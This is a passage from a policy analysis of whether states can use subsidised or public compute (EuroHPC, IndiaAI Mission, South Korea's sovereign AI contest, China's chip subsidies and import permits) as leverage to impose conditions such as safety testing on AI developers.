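Users who are granted access face mild conditions. According to EuroHPC JU, AI Factory users generally agree to acknowledge the machines in their publications, contribute to events and submit a final report. These general terms do not require a safety test or a delay before release. Some calls have stricter terms, but the user data mostly show who accepts light requirements.

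### Mistral's time on Leonardo

Mistral, the best-known European developer of large language models, used a public supercomputer within months of its founding in France in 2023. *Mistral 7B*, the October 2023 paper on its first model, thanks the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, for their resources and help, and the neocloud CoreWeave for helping to run Mistral's cluster. The paper does not specify how much of the work was done on Leonardo and how much on the cluster.

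Mistral published the weights of that model under a licence that let anyone use them, including commercially. The company built its reputation on free releases, so it may have done this without any public condition requiring it. In February 2024 it withheld the weights of a stronger model, Mistral Large, and sold access through Microsoft's cloud and its own service. Any terms attached to Leonardo evidently did not oblige Mistral to publish its later models. It released Mistral Large 3 openly in December 2025, when doing so again suited its strategy.

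By then Mistral had other ways of getting chips. In June 2025 it announced its own computing service, which was to start with 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at a site south of Paris. Three months later it raised €1.7 billion from investors led by the lithography company ASML. Some of the money was public, since France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, was among the shareholders. But the French state was now a minority investor, and Mistral no longer depended on being allocated time on a public supercomputer.

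Mistral needed far more chips than Leonardo could spare and wanted to sell computing services to others, which a research machine could hardly support. Nothing in this history suggests that it left public compute to escape the conditions on its use. Public compute helped the company when it had the fewest alternatives. The state could have asked for the most then, but there is no sign that it obtained a lasting commitment.

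The EU later used legislation to get some of what it might have asked for in return for computing time. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them, and companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties apply whether the developer trained the model on Leonardo or in a private data centre.

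### The Grand Challenges

The European Commission and EuroHPC attached clearer terms to the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition they launched in 2023. The four winners were Lingua Custodia of France, Multiverse Computing of Spain, Textgain of Belgium and Tilde of Latvia. EuroHPC JU reports that they shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. In return, they had to either release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, so a winner could meet the terms without releasing its model.

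Two million GPU-hours would keep 228 GPUs busy for a year. The chips in Leonardo are about a third as fast as an H100, and those in LUMI are slower still, so each award was worth at most about $1.8 million at the price of $2.74 per H100-hour. Mistral's planned 18,000 chips could supply the same number of hours in less than five days.

Companies like these lose little by publishing, and it can be good advertising. Tilde, which specialises in language technology for smaller European languages, released a 30-billion-parameter model in 2025 that it had trained on LUMI. Customers can still pay Tilde to adapt the model to their needs. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model, competitors could sell access to the same model. *C* is therefore much larger for OpenAI than for Tilde under the same condition.

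The successor competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, offered more compute and required more of applicants. According to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, applicants had to include a company established in the EU and under EU control, with a record of developing large models. They also had to commit to open science, compliance with the AI Act and broad access to the resulting models. The prize was up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, and applications closed in April 2026.

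If that share applied to all the GPUs in EuroHPC's running machines and the three it expected to add soon, it would come to about 1,400 GPUs, or 12.6 million GPU-hours, roughly six times an original award. That would be worth $34 million on the generous assumption that every chip is an H100. At its October 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much about every four hours.

The requirement of EU control excludes the American frontier developers, whatever else they would agree to. The promise to comply with the AI Act mostly repeats a legal duty, so it adds little to *C* or to what the state gets. The requirement to provide broad access to the model is more demanding. A developer that already plans to publish its weights loses nothing by accepting this, but one that plans to sell access to a closed model has a strong reason not to apply.

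### Banks that repaid their bailouts

Bank bailouts better show what happens when strong recipients dislike the conditions on public money. Under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks in 2008 and 2009. In February 2009 Congress tightened the limits on executive pay at banks that still held the money. At the larger recipients, senior executives could receive bonuses only as restricted shares worth at most a third of their annual pay. In June the Treasury allowed ten of the largest recipients to repay $68 billion.

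*Escaping TARP* (Linus Wilson and Yan Wendy Wu, 2012) compared banks that repaid their TARP funds in 2009 with banks that did not. Banks whose chief executives were highly paid in 2008 were significantly more likely to repay, as were larger banks and those with better profits, more capital and fewer bad loans. Banks that raised private capital in 2009 were also more likely to repay.

These results closely match the acceptance condition. Pay limits cost the most at banks with the highest pay, so *C* was higher there. Healthy banks that could raise private capital had a better outside option. The banks that remained under the limits were more often weak ones with modest pay, not the ones whose bonuses had angered the public.

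But the study cannot show that the pay limits caused all the departures. The law that tightened the limits also made repayment easier, by removing a rule that a bank must wait three years or first raise new private capital. Regulators had a say in who could repay, and they preferred healthy banks. Some of the largest banks had taken the money in October 2008 only under pressure from the Treasury, so they had wanted to leave from the start. Highly paid chief executives also tend to run large banks, and statistical controls may not fully separate the effect of pay from that of size.

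TARP differs from public compute in other ways. A developer cannot return chip-hours it has used the way a bank can return money, so a condition that applies after the work is done is harder to escape. The pay limits also affected the executives who decided whether to repay, whereas a safety test would cost the company money without directly cutting its managers' pay, so they might tolerate it more readily. A developer would therefore probably be slower to abandon a useful public machine than the banks' response to TARP implies. That response still suggests that a government should expect to lose its strongest recipients first if it tightens the terms after they have found other sources.

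### What programmes for small users can achieve

Supporters of conditional public compute can reply that a programme doesn't need to reach today's frontier developers to be useful, because a small firm that accepts conditions now may train a frontier model later. Mistral went from using a public supercomputer to planning a data centre with 18,000 chips in less than two years. For the state to benefit, the conditions would have to keep applying as the company grew.

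Such a condition might cost the government surprisingly little. Suppose the state offers a start-up 2 million GPU-hours worth $1.8 million. In return, if the company ever trains a frontier model, it must delay the release by two weeks for testing, which would cost it $100 million. A founder who sees a 1 percent chance of training such a model would accept, because the expected cost is $1 million. At 5 percent, the expected cost rises to $5 million, and the founder would refuse unless the company had no other way to get chips.

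This is adverse selection, because the state doesn't know how likely each founder thinks success is, and the companies most likely to matter are the first to refuse. Even without that problem, if 1 percent of companies succeed, the state must make 100 awards to bind one future frontier developer. Those awards would be worth $180 million, more than the market value of a year's time on Isambard-AI. The state would then have to enforce the promise against a rich company with good lawyers, perhaps under a new owner or in another country.

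Supporters also hope early conditions will become norms. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) argued that projects receiving more compute should face more review of their possible risks. They chose compute as the trigger because a model's abilities tend to grow with the amount used to train it, while the eventual uses of a general-purpose model are hard to predict. They hoped NAIRR would help write guidelines for responsible AI research and set a standard for others. In *Future of Compute Review* (2022), their response to the British government's review of computing, they made the same proposal for a possible national compute fund.

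EuroHPC grants Playground and Fast Lane requests in the order they arrive, while a panel of experts evaluates Large Scale ones. The panel chooses among competing projects, which is different from checking whether a model could be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic published their first safety frameworks in late 2023, before the NAIRR pilot opened, so at least these norms did not come from conditions on public compute. The US Defense Department spread the programming language COBOL through its purchases, but it was a major customer of the companies it wanted to influence. Public compute programmes don't have that leverage over frontier developers, and there is little evidence that their conditions shape industry practice.

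The third argument, that public machines let outsiders study the safety of models, is stronger. Heim and Anderljung feared that without compute, academics would be unable to scrutinise the largest systems. Their example was BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run. A university department may not own a suitable machine, but a modest award of time on a public one would be enough. Researchers do not need the developer's permission if the weights are public, and the state needs no leverage over the developer.

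Outside researchers who study closed models are often limited more by access than by compute. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 probably needed less than $100 of compute, because the researchers could send questions to the model through OpenAI's paid service. Training PaLM, a Google model of that period, cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million. Modern safety studies can be much more expensive than the GPT-3 study, especially if they test agents on long tasks. But even with public compute, outside researchers need the developer's consent to examine a closed model's internal workings.

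Heim and Anderljung proposed that NAIRR host models for researchers or connect them to models on the developers' own computers. They expected academics to cooperate more readily than companies with a profit motive, and suggested that NAIRR might compensate private developers for access. OpenAI's donation to the NAIRR pilot shows that a developer will sometimes provide model access without payment, but the donor can decide which models to include and when to stop.

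## India and South Korea: subsidised GPUs for national model developers

India and South Korea have directed public compute to companies that train their own large models, whereas European and American programmes mostly serve researchers and small firms. Both governments attached conditions to the compute. India may become a shareholder in its main recipient, Sarvam AI, and South Korea removed the internet company Naver from its programme for reusing parts of a Chinese model. But the conditions mostly concerned a model's origin, its languages and who may use it, and most of the companies that accepted them were already planning such models.

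### How the IndiaAI Mission buys GPU time

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years. According to a white paper by Jain and Thakur, of the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, 45.6 billion rupees of that is for compute. At 90 rupees to the dollar, the rounded rate used for all conversions here, the total is $1.15 billion and the compute share is about $507 million.

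The state does not own most of the chips. Cloud companies bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, and the government contracts with the successful bidders. According to a parliamentary answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the government wanted 10,000 GPUs in the first round and was offered 18,693, at an average of 115.85 rupees ($1.29) an hour, 42 percent below market prices. The mission pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill, according to the National e-Governance Division (2025). By December 2025 the programme had more than 38,000 GPUs, which users could rent for about 65 rupees ($0.72) an hour. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reported that the total had passed 45,000 by June 2026.

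Not all of these chips were ready for use when the government announced them. Outlook Business reported that, at an earlier stage, only about 17,374 of the about 34,333 chips under contract were installed and running. Spending also fell behind. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut its estimate for 2025–26 from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion.

In October 2026, when SpaceX could not find chips to rent anywhere, India had too few customers for its GPUs, according to a senior official in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The cloud companies had asked to sell their capacity worldwide at commercial rates, and the government agreed in order to keep them profitable. It also planned to buy five years of time on the next 10,000 GPUs in advance and allocate it as people applied. The cloud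 companies got these better terms because the programme could not run without them. A foreign developer would rent these chips under a contract with a cloud company, so the Indian government would have no compute of its own to withhold.

### Sarvam AI's 4,096 chips

Most of India's subsidy goes to developers of foundation models. Of the 12.75 billion rupees ($142 million) committed up to 8 October 2026, 83 percent was for these developers and 0.8 percent was for researchers, students and fellows. The figures are from a count by the news site ThePrint, cited by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*

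The largest single allocation went to Sarvam, a start-up founded in Bengaluru in 2023. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, according to *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model*. The cloud company Yotta supplied 4,096 H100s. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* puts the project's cost at 2.47 billion rupees ($27 million) and the subsidy at 987 million rupees ($11 million). At 140 rupees an hour, roughly Business Standard's reported price for an H100, the full project cost would buy 17.6 million chip-hours, enough to run all 4,096 chips for six months.

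The article's figures imply a subsidy of 40 percent, despite its headline. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar also put the discount at 40 percent and said the money went to the cloud providers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sarvam AI Co-founder Clarifies Use of Chinese Models Amid Controversy*. But the government's Press Information Bureau has described support of up to 25 percent, through a mix of grants and equity.

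After a 40 percent discount, Sarvam would have paid 84 rupees, or $0.93, per GPU-hour. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, so Sarvam would have saved about $13.5 million on 17.6 million hours. That puts India's leverage over Sarvam at roughly $11 million to $14 million, or more if Sarvam could not have found so many connected chips elsewhere. This was a large sum for a company that had announced $41 million of investment in December 2023.

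Sarvam delivered most of what it had promised. In February 2026, it published the weights of a 105-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch, according to CiOL's *Sarvam AI Defends Foreign Model Hosting, Says Token Factory Uses Private GPU*. It also launched a 30-billion-parameter model. Soket AI, another of the first four companies selected, had been working on a model with about 120 billion parameters, but the one it unveiled in November 2026 had 26 billion.

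### Publication, equity and the limits of the conditions

The companies keep the intellectual property in their models, according to a government reply to parliament reported in Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission*. They can sell the models, but the government may also use them for the public good, an official said in Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. Jain and Thakur add that the government expects the models to be available on AIKosh, its public repository. The government pays in stages as each developer reaches agreed milestones.

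The conditions did not conflict with Sarvam's plans, since the company had already released smaller models and Indian languages were its main market. The subsidised chips probably let it train a much larger model than it could otherwise have afforded, but there is little sign that the conditions changed what kind of model it built.

A less usual condition was equity. In return for the compute, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must later convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*, citing The Economic Times, reported an expected stake of 1 to 2 percent in a company valued at about $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. An $11 million subsidy would buy only 0.7 percent at that valuation, so a larger stake would need a discounted share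 price or further support. In July 2026, Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* still described the stake as a proposal.

Taking shares leaves the state less room to ask for anything else. If Sarvam gives up shares worth $11 million for an $11 million subsidy, it gains nothing overall, except perhaps access to scarce chips. Any further burdensome condition would then make the deal worse than refusing. A stake of 1 or 2 percent also gives the state very little say over how the company tests or releases its models. However, the state gains if Sarvam succeeds, which it would not with a grant.

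In 2026 Sarvam raised $234 million in private money in the first part of a funding round, more than twenty times the subsidy. On 16 November it opened Token Factory, a service that sells access to models from several developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Barik, in *Why is Sarvam AI offering Chinese AI models*, describes how this is awkward for a programme meant to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI.

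Kumar replied that Token Factory ran on GPUs that Sarvam had obtained privately. S Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, also defended the company. He said that hosting the models broke none of the mission's principles, that AI companies needed revenue, and that the government was still supporting Sarvam's work towards a trillion-parameter model (Aryan, 2026, *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*). The conditions applied only to the model that Sarvam trained with subsidised chips.

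### South Korea's contest

In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT began supporting five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. The government planned to remove weaker teams at each review and choose two winners by the end of 2026. The teams had to design and train their models themselves. The government was investing about 200 billion won ($136 million), according to The Korea Times (2025).

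The January 2026 review gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinions and 25 for user opinions, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. LG led in all three categories. The ministry eliminated NC AI for its low scores. Naver scored well enough to stay, but its model used an image-processing component, including its weights, from Alibaba's Qwen, according to VentureSquare. The ministry ruled that this broke the requirement for original work and eliminated Naver too, although it had planned to remove only one team.

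The ministry then opened an extra place, and Naver and NC AI could apply again. An official promised the new team the same support as the other teams and the title "K-AI company", according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*. Naver and NC AI declined, as did Kakao and KT, two large technology companies that had lost at the preliminary stage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender for AI foundation model* (2026).

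Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the place, but the ministry removed it in August 2026 despite its strong results on global benchmarks, leaving LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports an increase in GPU support from about 768 Nvidia B200 chips to 1,000. If each team gets 1,000 and a B200 counts as 2.53 H100s, renting one team's chips for a year would cost about $61 million at October's price. Those chips would equal about 0.15 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

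### Why large companies joined, and why they stayed away

The table compares state support with each recipient's own resources. The Korean figures assume that the five teams shared the $136 million equally.

| Recipient | State support | Own resources | Support as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam, at selection | $11 million | $41 million of investment announced in 2023 | 27% |
| Sarvam, in 2026 | $11 million | $234 million raised in 2026 | 5% |
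| Upstage | $27 million | about $45 million raised in August 2025 | 60% |
| SK Telecom | $27 million | about $12 billion of revenue in 2024 | 0.2% |

The support was large enough to explain why Upstage accepted the rules, but SK Telecom accepted the same rules for support worth less than a day of its revenue. SK Telecom and Naver both sell GPU time and appear to have relied mainly on their own chips at first, although it is not clear how much. Free compute was probably not what attracted them. Koreans often described the contest as the selection of a national AI team, and a place in it could help a company win customers and recruit researchers.

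Companies that compete for public support also risk their reputations if they are eliminated. Suppose a company considering the extra place would receive $15 million of support and spend $20 million on a new model. Surviving the next review would bring it $20 million worth of prestige and later support, while elimination would harm its reputation by $20 million. With these invented figures, entering is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is at least 62.5 percent. For a start-up with no reputation to lose, the threshold would be 25 percent. An industry insider gave a similar explanation in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), saying many companies saw "limited returns relative to the risks". The insider also thought the ministry had announced the extra round too abruptly for newcomers to catch up.

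Regular eliminations help a state enforce its conditions, because a team that breaks them loses the next stage's chips as well as its title. The ministry's threat was believable because it had other teams to support, and it carried out the threat against Naver, which many had expected to win. But the threat could not make Naver accept the condition once the company no longer wanted the place. Naver returned to its own business, where it could use any components it liked.

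The originality rule may have had more effect on SK Telecom. In July 2025 the company released a model built on Qwen and another that it had trained from scratch. For the contest it trained a model with 519 billion parameters, and then one with 688 billion (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). The rule therefore probably moved SK Telecom towards one of two approaches it was already taking. It is harder to tell whether the contest made the models larger. LG's Lim Woo-hyung said that LG had to scale up its model to compete with the world's best.

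After the August review, the ministry considered a major restructuring because Korean models were still far behind the frontier, according to Money Today (2026). One option was to concentrate the GPUs on a single large model. The chosen developer would then have more to lose by leaving, but the ministry would have no rival team to give the chips to.

### Few conditions about safety

India's selection criteria come closest to a safety condition. According to Janmabhumi, applicants had to commit to reducing bias and following data protection, security and ethical guidelines, and had to comply with Indian law, which already bound them. A developer could meet these criteria without submitting its model to a state institute for testing or delaying a release.

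Lee reports praise for the risk management of LG's model, so South Korea's evaluators evidently paid some attention to safety, though it was not one of the three scoring categories in January. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Even at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000 B200s would need about 17 months to perform that many, so a team would need many more chips before these duties applied to its model.

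### What a comparable offer to a frontier developer would cost

India paid 40 percent of the computing bill for Sarvam's project. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At that rate, paying the same share of Anthropic's bill would cost about $7.2 billion a year, more than six times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget.

OpenAI and Anthropic already train their models from scratch, so South Korea's originality rule would not change how they work. India's expectation of publication would burden them far more than it burdened Sarvam, as with the open-release terms of Europe's Grand Challenges.

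National status is harder to value. It seems to have persuaded SK Telecom to take part, though the company had little need for the money, so a government might offer a frontier developer recognition as well as chips. But SK Telecom sells mainly to Koreans, while the leading American developers sell worldwide and are already famous. National status would probably matter to them only if it led to government contracts or protected them from restrictions.

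## China: state influence where advanced chips are scarce

Government offers of discounted compute in India and South Korea were worth little more than the discount to companies that could rent good chips elsewhere. Chinese developers have far fewer alternatives. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, and Beijing limits imports of some chips that Washington allows. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can afford huge numbers of chips, but neither government lets them buy freely. China is therefore a good case for studying whether a chip shortage gives a state leverage over capable developers.

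### Prices and empty warehouses

Chinese chip designers could supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about 1 million made overseas and an expected 1.6 million from Huawei, while demand was well above 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A Chinese state-backed institute, cited in Assodigitale's *Cina, la domanda di capacità AI cresce del 417%* (2026), found that demand for AI computing rose 417 percent from a year earlier in the first quarter, while supply rose 128 percent.

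Nvidia's chips came to cost far more in China than abroad. A rack of B300s, which American law bars from sale to China, cost about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China in October. In January, Malay Mail's *Sources* (2026) reported that a module of eight H200s was expected to cost 1.5 million yuan. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for an eight-chip server, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

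Asking prices can be higher than what buyers pay. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a university procurement result that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. That is about $65,000 per chip at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the rounded rate used here, and still more than twice the $27,000 Nvidia had planned to charge Chinese customers.

Rents alone would wrongly suggest that advanced chips are easier to get in China than abroad. A report by the price-data company SMM, apparently from September 2026, put the highest monthly rent for a server of eight H100s near Shanghai at 87,000 yuan, or about $2.25 per chip-hour. The world market price for an H100 on 7 September was $3.28 per hour. But one customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month rental found no machine, and another, looking for 16 H100 servers, was willing to take ten H200 servers instead.

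The price of the B300 is better evidence of *v*, the value of an extra chip-hour. If the rack contains eight chips, as its foreign price suggests, a Chinese buyer pays $275,000 more per chip than a foreign buyer. Spread over four years of continuous use, the premium alone is almost $8 per chip-hour. A state that could sell 1,000 such racks at the foreign price would offer buyers a benefit of $2.2 billion, compared with $131 million for a year's free use of Britain's Isambard-AI. The $2.2 billion figure is probably too high, because so many new racks would lower the Chinese price.

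### Cheap electricity and compute vouchers

Chinese local governments offer help with conditions attached. By November 2025, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had announced plans to cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used only approved Chinese chips, according to TechChannel News' *China cuts data centre energy costs to rev up homegrown chip adoption*. investingLive (2025) reported that the discounts excluded facilities still using Nvidia's advanced chips. It is unclear whether the discounts still applied at the end of 2026.

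Chinese chips use 30 to 50 percent more power than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. A data centre that uses 50 percent more electricity at half price still spends 25 percent less on power, but the discount does little to offset the other costs of switching chips.

Halving the electricity price in Inner Mongolia would save an amount equal to less than 3 percent of the rent on a server with Chinese chips, if it draws 15 kilowatts all year. Computing centres there pay about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, so the saving would be about 21,700 yuan ($3,200) a year. SMM reports an asking rent of 66,000 yuan a month, or 792,000 yuan a year, for each server in a cluster of Huawei's 910C chips.

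A developer is unlikely to switch its main training work to less suitable chips for the electricity discount. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The discount is more likely to affect inference (running finished models), which Chinese companies increasingly do on domestic chips anyway.

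At least 17 Chinese cities had also promised companies vouchers to help them rent compute, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, according to Silicon UK's *China Offers Start-Ups AI Computing Vouchers*. At the rent SMM reports, $280,000 would rent about 14 H100s for a year.

In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers totalling 600 million yuan, or about $90 million, to help companies rent chips. The city would pay up to 30 percent of a company's rent. Together with its districts, it could pay up to 100 percent for a maximum of one year, with priority for young and small companies, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025). The commission's call for new applications, *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), covers only chips rented from unaffiliated companies, so Alibaba, for example, could not claim for chips it rented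 from its own cloud business.

Shenzhen's programme was worth 500 million yuan a year and covered up to half the cost of renting computing power, or 60 percent for start-ups, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*. Hangzhou had raised its annual total to 250 million yuan in *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024). The three cities' programmes total about $200 million, enough for the vouchers to matter to start-ups but not to Tencent.

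Vouchers also don't increase the supply of chips. A voucher would not have helped the customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month and found no machine. When supply is fixed, subsidies push up rental prices or move chips from one customer to another.

### Import permits

Beijing's strongest influence comes from orders. In September 2025 it banned certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025). Around the time of the electricity discounts, it also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). For private companies, the second ban resembles a condition on a subsidy. They could presumably avoid it by building without state money, but they cannot avoid import controls that way.

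President Trump allowed exports of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, in return for a 25 percent share of each sale. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million for 2026. But China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, must approve each purchase, and it approved very few.

In July 2026 Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy some H200s. The companies had to explain how many they needed and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The government also wanted them to give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept pursuing self-sufficiency.

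In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 per company, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them to stay outside the mainland and directed buyers towards Hong Kong. Hong Kong's data centres have a capacity of only about 581 megawatts, and one company's full allowance would need 125 megawatts. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, with about a third as much computing power as OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025.

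A permit for 10,000 H200s is worth about $380 million to a company if it can buy them from Nvidia at $27,000 each, compared with the university's price in China of about $65,000. That is more than a thousand times the value of a large city voucher, and the state doesn't have to buy or own the chips.

The value of an import permit is not leverage from public compute. A developer that turns down public compute can still buy chips, but it cannot lawfully import them without a permit. The table separates the state's offers from its orders.

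| Measure | What a company gains | What it must do | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial electricity discounts | up to half off its power bill | use only approved Chinese chips | offer |
| Shanghai compute vouchers | up to 30% of its rent, or 100% for a year with district help | rent from an unaffiliated provider to develop or apply AI | offer |
| Ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres | – | use Chinese chips | order, which a private builder may be able to avoid by refusing state money |
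| Approval of H200 imports | the right to import a limited number | justify the purchase and prioritise Chinese chips for inference | exemption from a general restriction |

A state can make its offers of chips more valuable by blocking imports, which leaves developers with fewer alternatives. But a government with that power can also require safety testing by law, and would not need to give away chips in return.

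### Leases in Southeast Asia and Europe

Chinese developers have paid heavily to rent compute abroad. Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asian data centres, and ByteDance and Alibaba sought similar long-term leases. Most of these data centres run chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy, such as the B300. American law allowed these rentals because it controlled where the chips went but mostly did not control who used them remotely.

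The start-up Moonshot AI discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Blackwell chips in Europe to run its models for customers. According to one source, Moonshot was asked to pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Neoclouds and their lenders wanted protection in case the US government banned the arrangement.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that Nvidia can legally sell to China. Their combined list price is over $35 billion, about 170 times the value of the three cities' voucher programmes, but buyers might receive only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested. Chinese companies had already bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* describes these cards as useful mainly for simpler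 AI work.

DeepSeek also sought 200,000 Huawei chips but got 16,000, according to an unconfirmed leaked transcript described in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). If that is accurate, even a developer willing to use domestic chips could not get enough of them. DeepSeek and Z.AI are building data centres of at least one gigawatt each in northern China, according to Inc. Russia. At that size, halving an electricity price of 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save more than $200 million a year, but the developers would still have to obtain enough chips.

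Officials have not always opposed the search for compute abroad. Shanghai's March 2025 plan for its cloud industry, *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）*, supported cloud companies that wanted to explore building AI infrastructure overseas. It also set a target for domestically controlled technology to provide more than 70 percent of the city's AI compute by 2027.

### Nvidia's 51 percent rule and the new American controls

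By November 2026 this workaround was becoming harder to use. Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. Its staff gave the instruction verbally during the summer, and the rule applied to new contracts worldwide, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the rule when AFP asked, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

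Under such a rule, a provider can expand its Chinese business only if it has enough other customers. To lease 100,000 GPUs to a Chinese company, it would need to rent about 104,000 to non-Chinese customers at similar prices. A global company such as Oracle might manage this, but a small Singaporean provider that built its business around ByteDance probably could not. One Singapore-based provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. The rule reduces the number of companies that can offer large leases to Chinese developers, so the remaining ones can charge more.

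The US Commerce Department announced a stricter rule on 15 November in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per Blackwell chip, the cluster Moonshot wanted in Europe would be about 27 times that size.

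Providers already above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In late November, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Some banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project that was to lease compute to ByteDance, and ByteDance might abandon the deal. It was unclear whether the shipping halt would last.

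If the restrictions hold, Chinese developers will depend more on domestic chips and on Beijing's import permits. American controls could then give the Chinese government more influence over the companies that the US government wants to hold back.

### Conditions on chips, not on models

The conditions reported for China's electricity discounts, vouchers and import permits concern the origin of chips and how companies use them. None requires a developer to submit a model for safety testing or delay its release. According to Inc. Russia, new data centre projects in China's designated national computing hubs must also cover more than 80 percent of their electricity use with renewable energy and meet standards for efficiency and use of capacity. Officials may have made other demands privately, since they gave much of their guidance on Nvidia purchases directly to companies.

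Since 2023, China has required providers of many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and file their models with the authorities. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality reported that 137 large models in the city had passed state filing. The filing requirement applies regardless of who supplied the chips, so Beijing has less reason to use subsidised compute to get developers to accept a review.

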